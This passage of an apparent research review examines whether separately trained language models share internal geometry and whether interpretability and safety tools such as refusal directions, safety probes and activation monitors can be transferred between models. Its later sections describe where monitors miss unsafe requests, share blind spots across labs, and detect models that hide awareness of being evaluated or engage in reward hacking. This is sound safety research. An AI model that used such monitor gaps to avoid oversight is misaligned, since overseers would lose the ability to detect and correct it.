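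Under the theory, a peak in similarity is poor evidence of a bottleneck. In the idealized network, each layer on the way up keeps all earlier results and adds a new one, because the network uses them again on the way down. The middle layers therefore store the most results, and they are also the most similar across languages.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similarity from alignment. A model's representations of two languages are similar if they have the same neighborhoods, and aligned if they use the same directions for the same content. In their experiments, a model aligned its two languages only when its training data included enough sentences that mixed the two. A common code within one model would need alignment, which CKA can't detect because it ignores rotation.

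Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026) claim more specifically, in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, that models of all kinds converge towards the structure of language. They looked up an item's ten nearest neighbors in one model, then the neighbors of those neighbors in another, and checked whether the original item was among them. They found it slightly more often when they started in the language model and returned through the vision model (0.577) than the other way round (0.566). The difference was in the same direction in 83% of 638 pairs.

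Such a small difference is weak support for a claim about where models are heading. Zhang and colleagues found in artificial data that the gap can arise just because one model's items lie closer together. The gap also didn't grow with model size, and comparing finished models can't show which direction either one moved. Their figures for language models alone are more useful. Across 406 pairs, CKA between the best-matching layers averaged 0.904, compared with 0.857 for vision models. Usama and Chang report only 0.612, and the difference shows how much the choice of layers affects these scores.

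### Similar arrangements with different routes

CKA doesn't measure whether a channel is a bottleneck, because that depends on what later layers do with the channel. Suppose two models have identical weights in their first 15 layers and different weights after that. Their CKA at layer 15 is exactly 1, because the activations there depend only on the layers up to that point. Yet dozens of later circuits might read "spider" from the same direction in one model, while in the other a single circuit might read it and pass the result along a path that no other circuit uses.

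Conversely, models can differ in arrangement and still compute the same thing. Dividing model A's first coordinate by three and multiplying its second by three gives model D in the table. If the next layer's weights undo this, both models produce identical outputs, although their CKA is 0.22 and they share no nearest neighbors. Shi and colleagues saw the effect of this freedom in simple linear networks trained to reconstruct their input. Without weight decay, a routine training setting, none of the 48 pairs of training runs at any given sample size met their standards for agreement on neighbors, distances or CKA. With weight decay and enough data, the pairs agreed reliably.

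CKA is also nearly blind to a workspace of the size reported in Claude, where word-linked signals account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. Suppose that two models each have 10% of their variance in a workspace and 90% elsewhere, that the two parts don't overlap, and that both spread over equally many directions. If the workspaces are identical and everything else is unrelated, CKA is

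$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 0.01$$

If two models have unrelated workspaces but are otherwise identical, their CKA is 0.99. Two models could also have the same workspace and a CKA of almost zero.

Landau and Keren (2026) argue on philosophical grounds in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that a matching pattern of activity doesn't establish what an internal state represents, because that also depends on how the rest of the system uses the state. Testing whether two models share a bottleneck would therefore mean making the same change to the same concept in both and checking whether the same later operations respond. Comparing J-lens vectors comes closer to this test than comparing whole activations, because J-lens vectors reflect effects on the output rather than variance.

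## Whether one model's directions work inside another

Murphy and Brostow compared the J-lens vectors of 23 language models, then moved vectors from one model into another to see whether the vectors kept their effect. The models belong to five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3) and have between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. All are base models, so similar post-training can't explain what they have in common.

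### How alike the arrangements are

Murphy and Brostow chose 1,456 English words that are single tokens in all five families. They calculated the angles between the words' J-lens vectors within each model and compared these angles across models using a version of CKA in which unrelated arrangements score 0. Between models from different families, the score averaged 0.50 in the first layer, rose to 0.78 by about 60% of the depth and stayed there until at least 87%. Shuffling the words reduced the score to 0.002.

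Some of this agreement comes from the output layer, since J-lens vectors are calculated from the unembedding. The unembeddings alone score 0.64. As a second control, Murphy and Brostow put random weights into every layer of ten models and kept only the trained input and output parts. These models still scored 0.57, because the residual stream carries vectors through random layers almost unchanged. Trained layers therefore add about 0.14 to the score from the unembeddings alone, or 0.21 to the score from the random-layer control.

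Removing statistics about which words occur together in text lowered the score only to 0.72. This makes simple word associations an unlikely explanation, but models trained on overlapping web pages could still have learned subtler patterns from them.

Agreement between models grew with model size mainly up to about 1 billion parameters and then leveled off, which suggests that scale alone doesn't push models towards a single arrangement. The Gemma 3 models scored below the others at every size (0.66 to 0.71). J-lens vectors are no more alike than ordinary activations, which scored 0.76, or 0.88 after the researchers capped extreme values.

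### Why rescaling gives angles a meaning

Comparing angles between directions is meaningful only if changing the angles would change what the model computes. In a network without rescaling, stretching the residual stream along one direction can change the angles, but the next layer's weights can undo the stretch and leave the output the same. Murphy and Brostow prove that the rescaling step in pre-norm transformers rules this out.

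When each block rescales its input to a typical size of 1, new weights can't always compensate for stretching one coordinate of the stream. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and someone doubles the first in every vector. The vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), but both rescale to (1.41, 0), and (0, 1) doesn't change at all. The block receives the same input as before for these two vectors, so its weights have to stay as they were. But (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), which rescales to (1.26, 0.63) instead of (1, 1), so with those weights the block's output changes.

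In general, if $n$ is the rescaling, $M$ a change to the stream and $T$ the compensating change in the block's weights, then

$$n(Mh) = T\,n(h)\ \text{ for all } h \neq 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M^{\top}M = c^2 I$$

The right-hand side means that $M$ can only rotate or reflect the stream and change its overall size, which preserves all angles. Some models also subtract the average coordinate before rescaling, which permits one further change, but that change doesn't affect J-lens vectors.

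The proof covers one model at a time, so it doesn't explain why two models should have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the angles match because the models are trained on the same world, as the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts. They also trained small image models in which a squashing function replaced the rescaling, and rotations between models worked about as well as before. But that function also permits only changes that preserve angles, so the experiment can't show whether normalization matters.

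### Carrying unseen words across

If two models arrange words at the same angles, a single rotation should turn one model's J-lens vectors into the other's. To find it, Murphy and Brostow subtract each model's average vector and compute

$$\sum_w v_w^B\,(v_w^A)^{\top} = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top}, \qquad R = U V^{\top}$$

where $v_w^A$ and $v_w^B$ are the vectors for word $w$ in models A and B. The sum records which directions in B go with which directions in A. The decomposition sorts these into matching pairs, with their strengths in $\Sigma$, and leaving out $\Sigma$ gives a map that turns vectors without stretching them. If the models differ in width, $R$ covers only the dimensions it can match.

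A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, so a good fit to the words used to fit it proves little. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, late-layer vectors reached 0.77, but even randomly paired words reached 0.40. The researchers therefore fitted each rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others with different stems. They tested 56 pairs of models, each with a source and a receiver from different families, using 17 of the 23 models.

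For each test word, the researchers added the rotated vector to the receiving model's stream and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. Adding the vector for "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". If the rotation works, the rotated vector should change these probabilities in a similar way to the receiving model's own vector for the same word.

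With a rotation, the two sets of side effects had a correlation of 0.72 at 87% of the depth. The best linear map, which can also stretch and skew vectors, reached 0.78. The ratio of the two is 92%, which Murphy and Brostow report as the share of the best linear map's transfer that a rotation recovers. About halfway up the network, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.85, which gives the same ratio.

The 92% thus compares two ways of translating a vector. It doesn't mean that a translated vector has 92% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. The table shows that this share varies widely with the receiving model and the measure. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and each additional nat multiplies a probability, or its odds, by about 2.7.

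| Source and receiver | Measure | Rotation | Best linear map | Receiver's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model to language model | match of side effects | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1 (by definition) |
| Language model to language model | rise of the intended word | 17.6 nats | 17.6 nats | 17.3 nats |
| Language model to Qwen3-VL, which also processes images | names the intended object | 87% | 84% | 99% |
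| Language model to SDXL, an image generator | draws the intended object | 55% | 66% | 89% |
| Language model to image classifier | rise of the intended class | 3.1 nats | 3.7 nats | 13.5 nats |
| Image classifier to language model | rise of the intended word | 3.1 nats | 3.7 nats | 15.7 nats |

A vector translated from one language model to another raises the intended word as much as the receiving model's own vector does, but its side effects match less well. Most of the gap between the rotation and the best linear map seems to come from differences in how widely each model's vectors spread along its own axes. After adjusting for these differences, Murphy and Brostow got a correlation of 0.77, almost the same as with the best linear map.

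The pushes in these experiments were very strong. Each added vector was about as long as a typical vector in the stream, and the researchers added it at nearly every position. A rise of 17.6 nats multiplies a word's probability by roughly 44 million. The experiment shows that directions in different models line up, but a receiving model might not respond in the same way to a translated signal of ordinary strength.

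J-lens vectors are also not especially easy to translate between models. When Murphy and Brostow represented each word by its average activation instead, the rotation reached 0.81 and the best linear map 0.89. They also steered models from different families, each with its own vectors, and compared the side effects. The side effects correlated at 0.44 to 0.51 for J-lens vectors and 0.62 to 0.68 for average activations. If a shared workspace were the main reason for the agreement, we would expect J-lens vectors to agree more than ordinary activations, but they agree less.

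### Image and video models

Qwen3-VL and SDXL learned from images paired with text, which could have taught them to represent things the way language models do. To rule this out, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers that had seen only pictures and category numbers. Rotated vectors worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model, but they had only 20 to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. About two thirds of the rise also went to related categories, so much of what transferred was general. The intended category rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The classifiers' categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, so they still learned some human structure from the labels.

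In other vision models, Murphy and Brostow found no agreement in J-lens vectors that they could attribute to the image network. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 14 DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, which learn from images without labels. The J-lens vectors of these models shared 14% of nearest neighbors with those of language models, after a correction for chance, while versions with random layers shared 17%. The DINO models' ordinary activations did resemble those of language models, with 22% shared neighbors. Models that match images with captions, such as CLIP, had J-lens vectors that agreed with each other, but they agreed about as well when their image networks had random weights, so the agreement came from the text side.

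Murphy and Brostow conclude that J-lens agreement appears to require an end-to-end semantic readout, meaning a network that leads from its input to words or named categories. But one of their own results suggests that adding a classifier that does some processing of its own may be enough. The video model V-JEPA 2 learned without labels, and its developers left it unchanged when they added a small classifier with four attention layers. The model's J-lens vectors matched those of ordinary video classifiers, and rotations between them worked in both directions. This comparison did not include language models.

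The video tests also included a convolutional network, which has no attention and recognizes 400 kinds of human action. Rotations between it and five video transformers worked as well as rotations among the transformers. Across all these models, rotations recovered 98% of the effect of the best linear map. A network that only names the action in a clip has little need for a workspace that supports flexible reasoning. If it still shares J-lens geometry with transformers, shared geometry is weak evidence that models share a workspace.

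### Directions for correctness, sentiment and language

Many concepts that researchers want to detect or change do not correspond to a single word. Researchers often find a direction for such a concept by subtracting the average activation for one kind of example from the average for another. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved such directions between 11 models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

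Armstrong and colleagues used 50 multiple-choice questions with known answers to find a direction that points from wrong answers to right ones. They then projected each possible answer's activation onto the direction and chose the answer with the highest value. In most of the models, this beat the model's own ranking of the answers by a wide margin. Another direction separates positive from negative film reviews. To move a direction from one model to another, they ran both models on the same unlabeled texts and fitted a linear map from one residual stream to the other.

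How well a direction translates depends on the texts used to fit the map. With a map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions, the translated correctness direction achieved 77% of the improvement that the receiving model's own direction gives on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but only 16% on ARC, a set of science questions. Adding unlabeled texts of the kind the direction operates on raised these figures to 98% and 88%. The accuracy of translated sentiment directions rose from 82% to 90%, the same as that of the receiving models' own directions.

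The ordinary questions already included 600 from ARC. But the correctness direction reads a question followed by a possible answer, and the map had seen only questions. Armstrong and colleagues express this as a coverage score:

$$c = \frac{\|\delta\,(X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Here $\delta$ is the direction, $X$ contains the source model's activations on the texts used for fitting, and $\lambda$ is a penalty that stops the map from relying on patterns supported by little data. Along an axis on which the activations have a total squared spread of $s$, the map keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of the direction's component. It keeps 90% if $s$ is nine times the penalty, and nothing if the activations don't vary along that axis. For ARC, the additional texts raised average coverage from 0.58 to 0.83.

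A fully covered direction provably transfers exactly if the two models' activations are linearly related. That relation isn't guaranteed, but it seems to hold well enough within the range of texts used for fitting, and it broke down outside that range. A map fitted on one subject area explained 48% of the variation in new activations from the same area, but in other areas it typically did worse than guessing the average activation. The models' activations had an average CKA of 0.84, so even highly similar models need a map fitted on texts from the subject area where it will be used.

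Coverage may also explain why some directions transferred much better than others in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025). They used ordinary web text to fit linear maps between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, then transferred directions that make a model answer in another language. With the German direction from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B answered in German 83% of the time, compared with 85% for its own direction. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Directions for languages that were more common in the web text generally transferred better. However, the larger model's own direction is an imperfect baseline. For French, it worked only 9% of the time, while the transferred direction worked 69% of the time.

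Chen and colleagues also joined pairs of models, using a linear map to connect the first layers of one to the last layers of the other. GPT-2 small joined to GPT-2 medium predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small alone (a loss of 3.08 against 3.07). Gemma 2 2B joined to Gemma 2 9B did considerably worse than either model alone (3.28, against 2.52 for 2B and 2.36 for 9B). Yet mapping the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's stream and back degraded performance by less than 1%. The larger model can evidently hold nearly all of the smaller model's information in its stream, but its later layers can't use all of it in that form.

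Features that track sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while features that track meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings, which have no counterpart in smaller models.

A single direction seems easier to transfer between models than a full description of a model's state. *VERS* (2026) took a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, where it shortens written reasoning, and mapped it into larger Qwen3 models. It worked at every size tested, up to 235 billion parameters, after the researchers adjusted its strength for each model. They also took a tool that describes the small model's activations in words and rebuilds them from the description, and tried it on two larger models. The rebuilt activations preserved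 63% of the variance in the small model but only 33 to 39% in the larger ones.

Steering can also appear to transfer when the translated direction adds little. Agarwal (2026) moved concept directions between five models with different architectures. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the translated directions succeeded in 71.0% of cases and the receiving models' own directions in 68.0%, which is not a statistically significant difference. But the baseline reached 65.7%, so translation added only about five percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues note that Agarwal's transfers got worse below about 1.7 billion parameters, whereas a direction for refusing requests transferred to their own smallest models without such a loss.

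### Moving a whole internal state

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) reports the least favorable result in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*. He tried to move everything a model represents about a question at one position into another model, instead of a single concept. Three of his four models, Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, are ordinary language models that read from left to right. The fourth is the encoder of FLAN-T5, in which every token can also attend to later ones.

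He trained a small network to translate one model's activations into another's, then checked whether the translated activations were closest to those for the correct question out of 20. They were 45 to 50% of the time between the left-to-right models, but only 5% of the time for FLAN-T5, which is the rate expected by chance.

Next, he inserted translated activations into a model that had only the prompt "Answer:" and let it write. He counted a transfer as successful if the text resembled the original question more than any of the 19 others. From Qwen2 to Phi-3, 7 of 30 trials succeeded, compared with none when he inserted the activation for a different question. Neither transfer into Mistral ever succeeded. Even in the successful trials, the text matched the question only loosely. For example, after he inserted the activation for "What is the square of 9?", the model wrote about the area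 of a triangle.

Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that transfer depends on the architecture. This is plausible for FLAN-T5, although testing one model isn't enough to separate the effect of attending in both directions from the effects of size and training. The failures with Mistral need another explanation, because it has the same basic layout as the other two models. He mentions its size, the choice of layer, its lack of instruction training and the reduced numerical precision he ran it at. Transfer into a Mistral model is possible, since correctness and sentiment directions transferred into a later, instruction-trained version of Mistral-7B in experiments by Armstrong and colleagues.

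He replaced the vector at one position with a complex state at its natural strength, while Murphy and Brostow added one strong word direction at nearly every position. The two results are compatible because models can share a direction for "dog" and still combine many such directions into a whole state in different ways.

### A common format and the four conditions

Shared geometry is relevant mainly to the first of the four conditions for a centralized bottleneck, that many components write to the channel and read from it. Those components need a common format, and separately trained models seem to develop similar formats for common words. But a J-lens vector sums up a direction's effect through all later layers, so it doesn't show whether many components read that direction or only one.

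The best evidence that several operations can use a translated direction comes from Qwen3-VL. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between language models' representations of two objects, such as elephant and dog, and added it to Qwen3-VL's representation of a dog photo. They then asked questions that name neither animal, such as whether the object has wheels or can fly. On questions whose answers differ between the two objects, the model answered as it would for a real photo of the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without the edit and at most 21% with the new object's name written into the prompt. The model clearly did more than repeat a word, but they made the edit at the end of the image-processing part, before the language layers, so the model may have processed the result like any other picture of an elephant. A test of the middle layers would translate the difference between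 "ant" and "spider" from one language model into another, then ask the second model how many legs the animal that spins webs has.

Capacity, meaning how many concepts can be active at once, is untested. Angles don't measure it, and Murphy and Brostow steered towards only one word or object at a time. Researchers could add 2, 5 or 25 translated concepts at once to find how many it takes before they begin to displace one another, and whether that number is similar across models.

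Researchers also haven't tested selectivity, or whether flexible reasoning depends on the shared directions. To test either, they would have to remove directions instead of adding them. They could remove the same concepts from all 23 models, because each model already has a vector for each of the 1,456 words.

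## Which safety tools could be carried between models

Safety researchers use tools that read a model's internal signals to monitor it, investigate odd behavior and sometimes change what it does. They can carry a tool to another model by refitting the method from scratch, translating the finished tool with a fitted map, or using it unchanged.

Refitting a tool on the new model depends least on convergence, because the model only needs to have the kind of signals the method looks for, and these can point in any direction. Translating a tool from one model to another works only if both arrange the relevant examples similarly enough for a single map to match them up. Using a tool unchanged requires both models to have the same coordinates, which separately trained models don't.

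None of this requires a centralized bottleneck. A shared workspace would add a reason to think that monitoring one small part of the residual stream would cover most of a model's flexible reasoning. Tests on open models have not reproduced selectivity, so the developers of those models don't have that reason yet.

### Refitting the Jacobian lens

Refitting the J-lens takes little compute. Most of it goes to backward passes, which trace how the output depends on earlier layers, and each text needs one pass for each dimension of the stream. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports that Nanda's team used 25 texts for Qwen 3.6 27B. Its stream has 5,120 dimensions, so this took 128,000 backward passes, while the 1,000 texts Anthropic used would need 5.12 million. The team also fitted a lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, using four texts and about an hour on eight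 Nvidia H200 data-center chips. That lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they didn't check it very hard.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on Hugging Face, offers lenses for eight open models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. Its maintainers used the same recipe of 25 texts each time, even for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four residual streams. For the related R-lens, however, they tried several versions of the method on two mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their MLPs for each token, and kept the one that gave the best readouts. A refitted tool can therefore differ between models in its method as well as its fitted values, which makes results harder to compare.

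Checking whether a refitted lens works is harder. The J-lens gives a ranked list of words even for an untrained network, so its output alone doesn't show whether a model has anything like a workspace. Researchers have to test the lens on questions whose intermediate steps are known and which the model can answer without written reasoning. In the replication on Qwen, a coding agent did most of the implementation well, but Nanda recommends checking the result by hand.

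### Moving a refusal direction

Several teams moved steering vectors between models before researchers worked out when this succeeds. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a linear map between the unembeddings of two models and used translated vectors to reduce toxic output in GPT-2 models. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) proposed that one linear map between two models could translate vectors for many concepts. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors translated from a Gemma model into a Llama model scored 5.6 points lower on a measure of steering than the Llama model's own vectors.

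The most thorough test of a safety-related direction comes from Armstrong and colleagues. They subtracted a model's average activation on 128 harmless instructions from its average on 128 harmful ones, which gives a direction that makes the model refuse. They then translated it into another model, added it while that model answered 64 harmless requests, and counted the refusals. The score is

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

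where $E_0$ is the refusal rate without any edit, and the other two are the rates with the translated direction and with the receiving model's own. If the model's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 50% and the translated one raises them to 27%, then $R$ is 54%.

That was the average over 100 pairs of models when the map was fitted on ordinary questions. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting texts raised the average to 102% of the native effect. A map fitted only on school math problems gave 2%, and random directions gave at most 1%. Model size made little difference. The direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had 101% of the native effect in a 70-billion-parameter one, and the reverse transfer had 96%. On average, at most 0.4% of steered replies broke down into fragments or repetition.

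These figures show that the translated direction causes refusal, but not that it makes a model safer, because refusing a harmless request is itself a mistake. The transfer also saved no work, since a direction built in the receiving model from the same 32 prompts already reached 97%. Choosing those prompts means sorting them into harmful and harmless, and those are the only labels a refusal direction needs.

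Translation is more useful when labels are hard to get. On the ARC science questions, a translated correctness direction worked about as well as one built from 25 labeled questions in the receiving model. A sentiment probe translated using 10 unlabeled reviews was about 9 percentage points more accurate than one built from 10 labeled reviews.

Armstrong and colleagues' coverage score, which needs no labels from the receiving model, partly predicts whether a translation will work. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 achieved 99% of the native effect on average, while those below 0.8 achieved 4%. The score doesn't help with choosing a source model, so the researchers inserted translated activations into the receiving model and measured how much its predictions changed. Choosing the source that changed them least raised the result with the ordinary map from 54% to 67%, compared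 with 80% for the best possible choice.

### Moving a safety probe

A probe only reads a model's activations, so it can be wrong without damaging the model. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) moved probes between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters each. To map activations between two models, they ran both on 600 neutral sentences and looked for the best rotation, as Murphy and Brostow did for word directions. They limited the study to reading because preliminary attempts to write translated activations back into a model had failed.

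The paper's safety probe is the average activation for unsafe prompts minus the average for safe ones, and a prompt's score is its activation's inner product with that difference. The test prompts came from XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous. The usual measure for such a probe is AUROC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes translated from another model had an AUROC of 0.97, only slightly below the 0.98 of the receiving models' own probes.

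The loss was larger when measured at a fixed threshold, which a working monitor needs. With the threshold set so that about 5% of safe prompts raised a false alarm, the models' own probes caught 86.0% of unsafe prompts and the translated probes caught 81.1%. Translation therefore increased the share of missed prompts by about a third, from 14.0% to 18.9%.

The probe's training method mattered more than the transfer did. With logistic regression, the standard method, the translated probe caught only 50.7%. Logistic regression can heavily weight directions in which activations vary little, and those directions line up poorly between models. Tuning the method for accuracy on the source model didn't solve the problem, because a probe that relies on that model's peculiarities scores well there but transfers badly.

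More flexible maps had a similar problem. They matched the neutral sentences better than the rotation did, but the probes they translated worked less well (a typical AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the rotation). A map that minimizes its error on neutral text shrinks whatever varies little in that text, which may include part of the signal a probe needs. A rotation can't shrink anything within the dimensions it covers. Armstrong and colleagues had good results with a flexible map, but only after adding texts of the kind their tool operates on. A developer who has only neutral text is therefore probably better off with a rotation.

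The angle between two models' probes is a poor predictor of transfer. On math problems, Alpman and Altun's translated probes had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the native ones but kept about 95% of their performance above chance. For example, if activations vary only in their first coordinate, the probes (1, 0) and (1, 3) rank every prompt identically, although their cosine is 0.32. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found the angle unreliable and advises auditors to measure transfer directly.

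Transfer was worse for sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's stated opinion. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simple probe and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression, partly because different prompts make each model change its answer. A probe that has learned which prompts do this to Qwen may make wrong predictions about Gemma even if it reads Gemma's activations perfectly. No map can correct this, so a monitor for a model's own tendencies needs labels from that model.

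Even where transfer works, it may not save many labels. On XSTest, four or fewer labeled examples were enough to train a native probe as good as the translated one. The other three main tasks required between 19 and 57. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original labeled texts are available and using transfer only when those texts are private, deleted or held by another company.

### Using a probe unchanged

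Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and residual streams of the same width, so a probe for one can run on the other without adjustment. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that doing this gave results no better than chance. The probe's numbers refer to different directions in the two models.

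Some safety probes have transferred between models that descend from the same weights. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes on successors of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, including distilled ones, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. The safety directions had rotated, but the probes still worked. This transfer is weak evidence for convergence, because the models got their coordinates from the same original model.

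Bakker and Louizos found a way to use one probe on unrelated models by changing how they describe the activations. They choose a few hundred example texts, called anchors, and run every model on them. Each new text $x$ then gets one number per anchor $a_i$:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a_i)\|}$$

Here $g$ joins the residual-stream vectors from all layers into one long vector, so $r_i$ is the angle between the text's vector and the anchor's. A request for help with fraud should be closer to anchors about theft than to anchors about cooking in any model. Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change these angles. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore run on another's without a fitted map, although each new model has to process the anchors once.

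The table compares native and transferred probes by AUROC. For Bakker and Louizos, the native probe also uses anchors. The transferred probe comes from the source model whose probe worked best on other models with known labels.

| What the probe predicts | Study | Native probe | Transferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts (XSTest) | Alpman and Altun | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| True statements (TruthfulQA) | Alpman and Altun | 0.87 | 0.82 |
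| Sycophantic changes of answer | Alpman and Altun | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Which answer option the model will choose | Bakker and Louizos | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Unsafe replies (BeaverTails) | Bakker and Louizos | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe replies (Toxic-chat) | Bakker and Louizos | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Whether GPT-OSS-20B will solve a math problem | Bakker and Louizos | 0.79 | 0.52 |

The fourth row shows that probes for a model's own behavior can transfer. Any model about to answer "B" must represent "B" in some form, and that signal has the same meaning in every model. Transfer can fail when the probe relies on features that accompany a behavior in one model but not in another. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a native probe predicted fairly well whether the model would solve a problem, so the information was there, but the rule learned from other models didn't apply to it. Bakker and Louizos point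 out that GPT-OSS was the only mixture of experts in this test, but it differs from the others in too many ways to identify the cause.

Anchors may also be less precise than a rotation. When Alpman and Altun tried the method on XSTest with their simple probe, it caught 40.6% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, about half as many as the rotated probe.

### Why average transfer is not enough

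Suppose a monitor catches 95% of unsafe requests on its original model and 80% after transfer. It keeps 84% of its recall but misses four times as many unsafe requests, 200 out of 1,000 instead of 50. A given loss of recall multiplies the misses more when the original monitor was better.

Probes that transfer well on average can still fail on particular models. Bakker and Louizos report that transferred probes keep, on average, at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC in each task area. But on TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance, even though that model's own probe did well. Their probes for unsafe replies were also much weaker on two newer models from families outside the original group. On Toxic-chat, AUROC was 0.73 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B. The BeaverTails scores were even lower, but they are very uncertain because these models gave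 few unsafe replies.

Averages over tools can also mislead. When Chen, Merullo and colleagues moved language-steering vectors between Gemma models, most vectors kept either nearly all of their effect, as for German, or almost none, as for Greek, so an average of 50% would describe hardly any of them.

The threshold can also fail even when the probe still ranks prompts well. Alpman and Altun used harmless prompts from a different dataset to set a threshold that should have given 5% false alarms. On XSTest, the translated probe then flagged 31% of safe prompts and the native probe flagged 27%, so the problem comes mainly from changing the data rather than the model. When the threshold was set using safe prompts from XSTest itself, false alarms stayed near 5%. A developer who moves a monitor to a new model often moves it to new users as well, and then has to reset the threshold using harmless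 requests from those users.

Checking recall takes labeled unsafe examples from the new model. About 100 would be enough to distinguish 95% recall from 80%, since the monitor would miss around 5 rather than 20. But Alpman and Altun needed fewer than 100 labels on each of their four main tasks to train a native probe that matched the translated one. For simple probes, then, transfer mostly provides a temporary monitor until someone collects labels, and until then nobody knows how many unsafe cases it misses.

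### Audits and production monitors

An auditing tool can be useful without always being right, because a person or another method can check what it finds. Nanda recommends using the J-lens this way. He considers it clearly useful for forming hypotheses about why a model did something, but less useful for confirming them. He expects many false positives and wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in a given investigation.

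One of Anthropic's case studies impressed him because the lens suggested that Claude was treating a piece of text as a prompt injection (instructions planted in the material a model reads). He would not have thought of that explanation himself. If the lens indicated that a model knew it was being tested, he would be only moderately more confident that it did.

Anthropic also gave the J-lens to an AI auditing agent. Nanda reports that it was somewhat better than sparse autoencoders in some settings but much worse at explaining reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. He suspects that no single token expresses the idea well, since "reward" has many other uses. He also doubts that the reference answers in these case studies were always correct, so the comparison is uncertain.

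Tools that produce whole sentences avoid the single-token limit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward them for being true. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

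Both parts start as copies of the model under study, so each new model needs its own pair, and training a pair takes far more compute than fitting a J-lens. In *VERS*, linear maps let a pair trained on a small Qwen3 model describe larger ones, but the descriptions contained only a small signal specific to the larger model. This failure is risky because both models read the same text, so a description can sound plausible while giving an auditor little information about how the larger model processed that text.

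Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defense. He says the team considers such monitors urgent because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

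The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. This applies even when a monitor is used on the model it was built for, and transferring it to another model adds further errors.

### Shared checks and shared blind spots

If models share enough structure, one laboratory's safety tools can protect the users of another's models. A company could train a probe on private examples of misuse and share only the probe and a set of harmless anchor texts. Developers could also build tools on small models and use them on large ones. Bakker and Louizos trained a probe for correct answers on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and it reached an AUROC of 0.95 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.96 for the large model's own probe. Transfer from the large model to the small one was near chance, probably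 because the small model often doesn't know the answer. Running a tool also requires access to the receiving model's activations, which companies don't provide to outside customers, so an outside auditor would need the developer's cooperation even if the tool transferred perfectly.

The shared structure can also cause many models to make the same mistakes. Suppose two companies each have a monitor that misses 10% of unsafe requests. If the misses are independent, 1% of unsafe requests get past both monitors. If the second monitor is a translated copy that makes the same mistakes, 10% get past both. In that case, a regulator who saw both monitors pass the same test would learn little from the second result.

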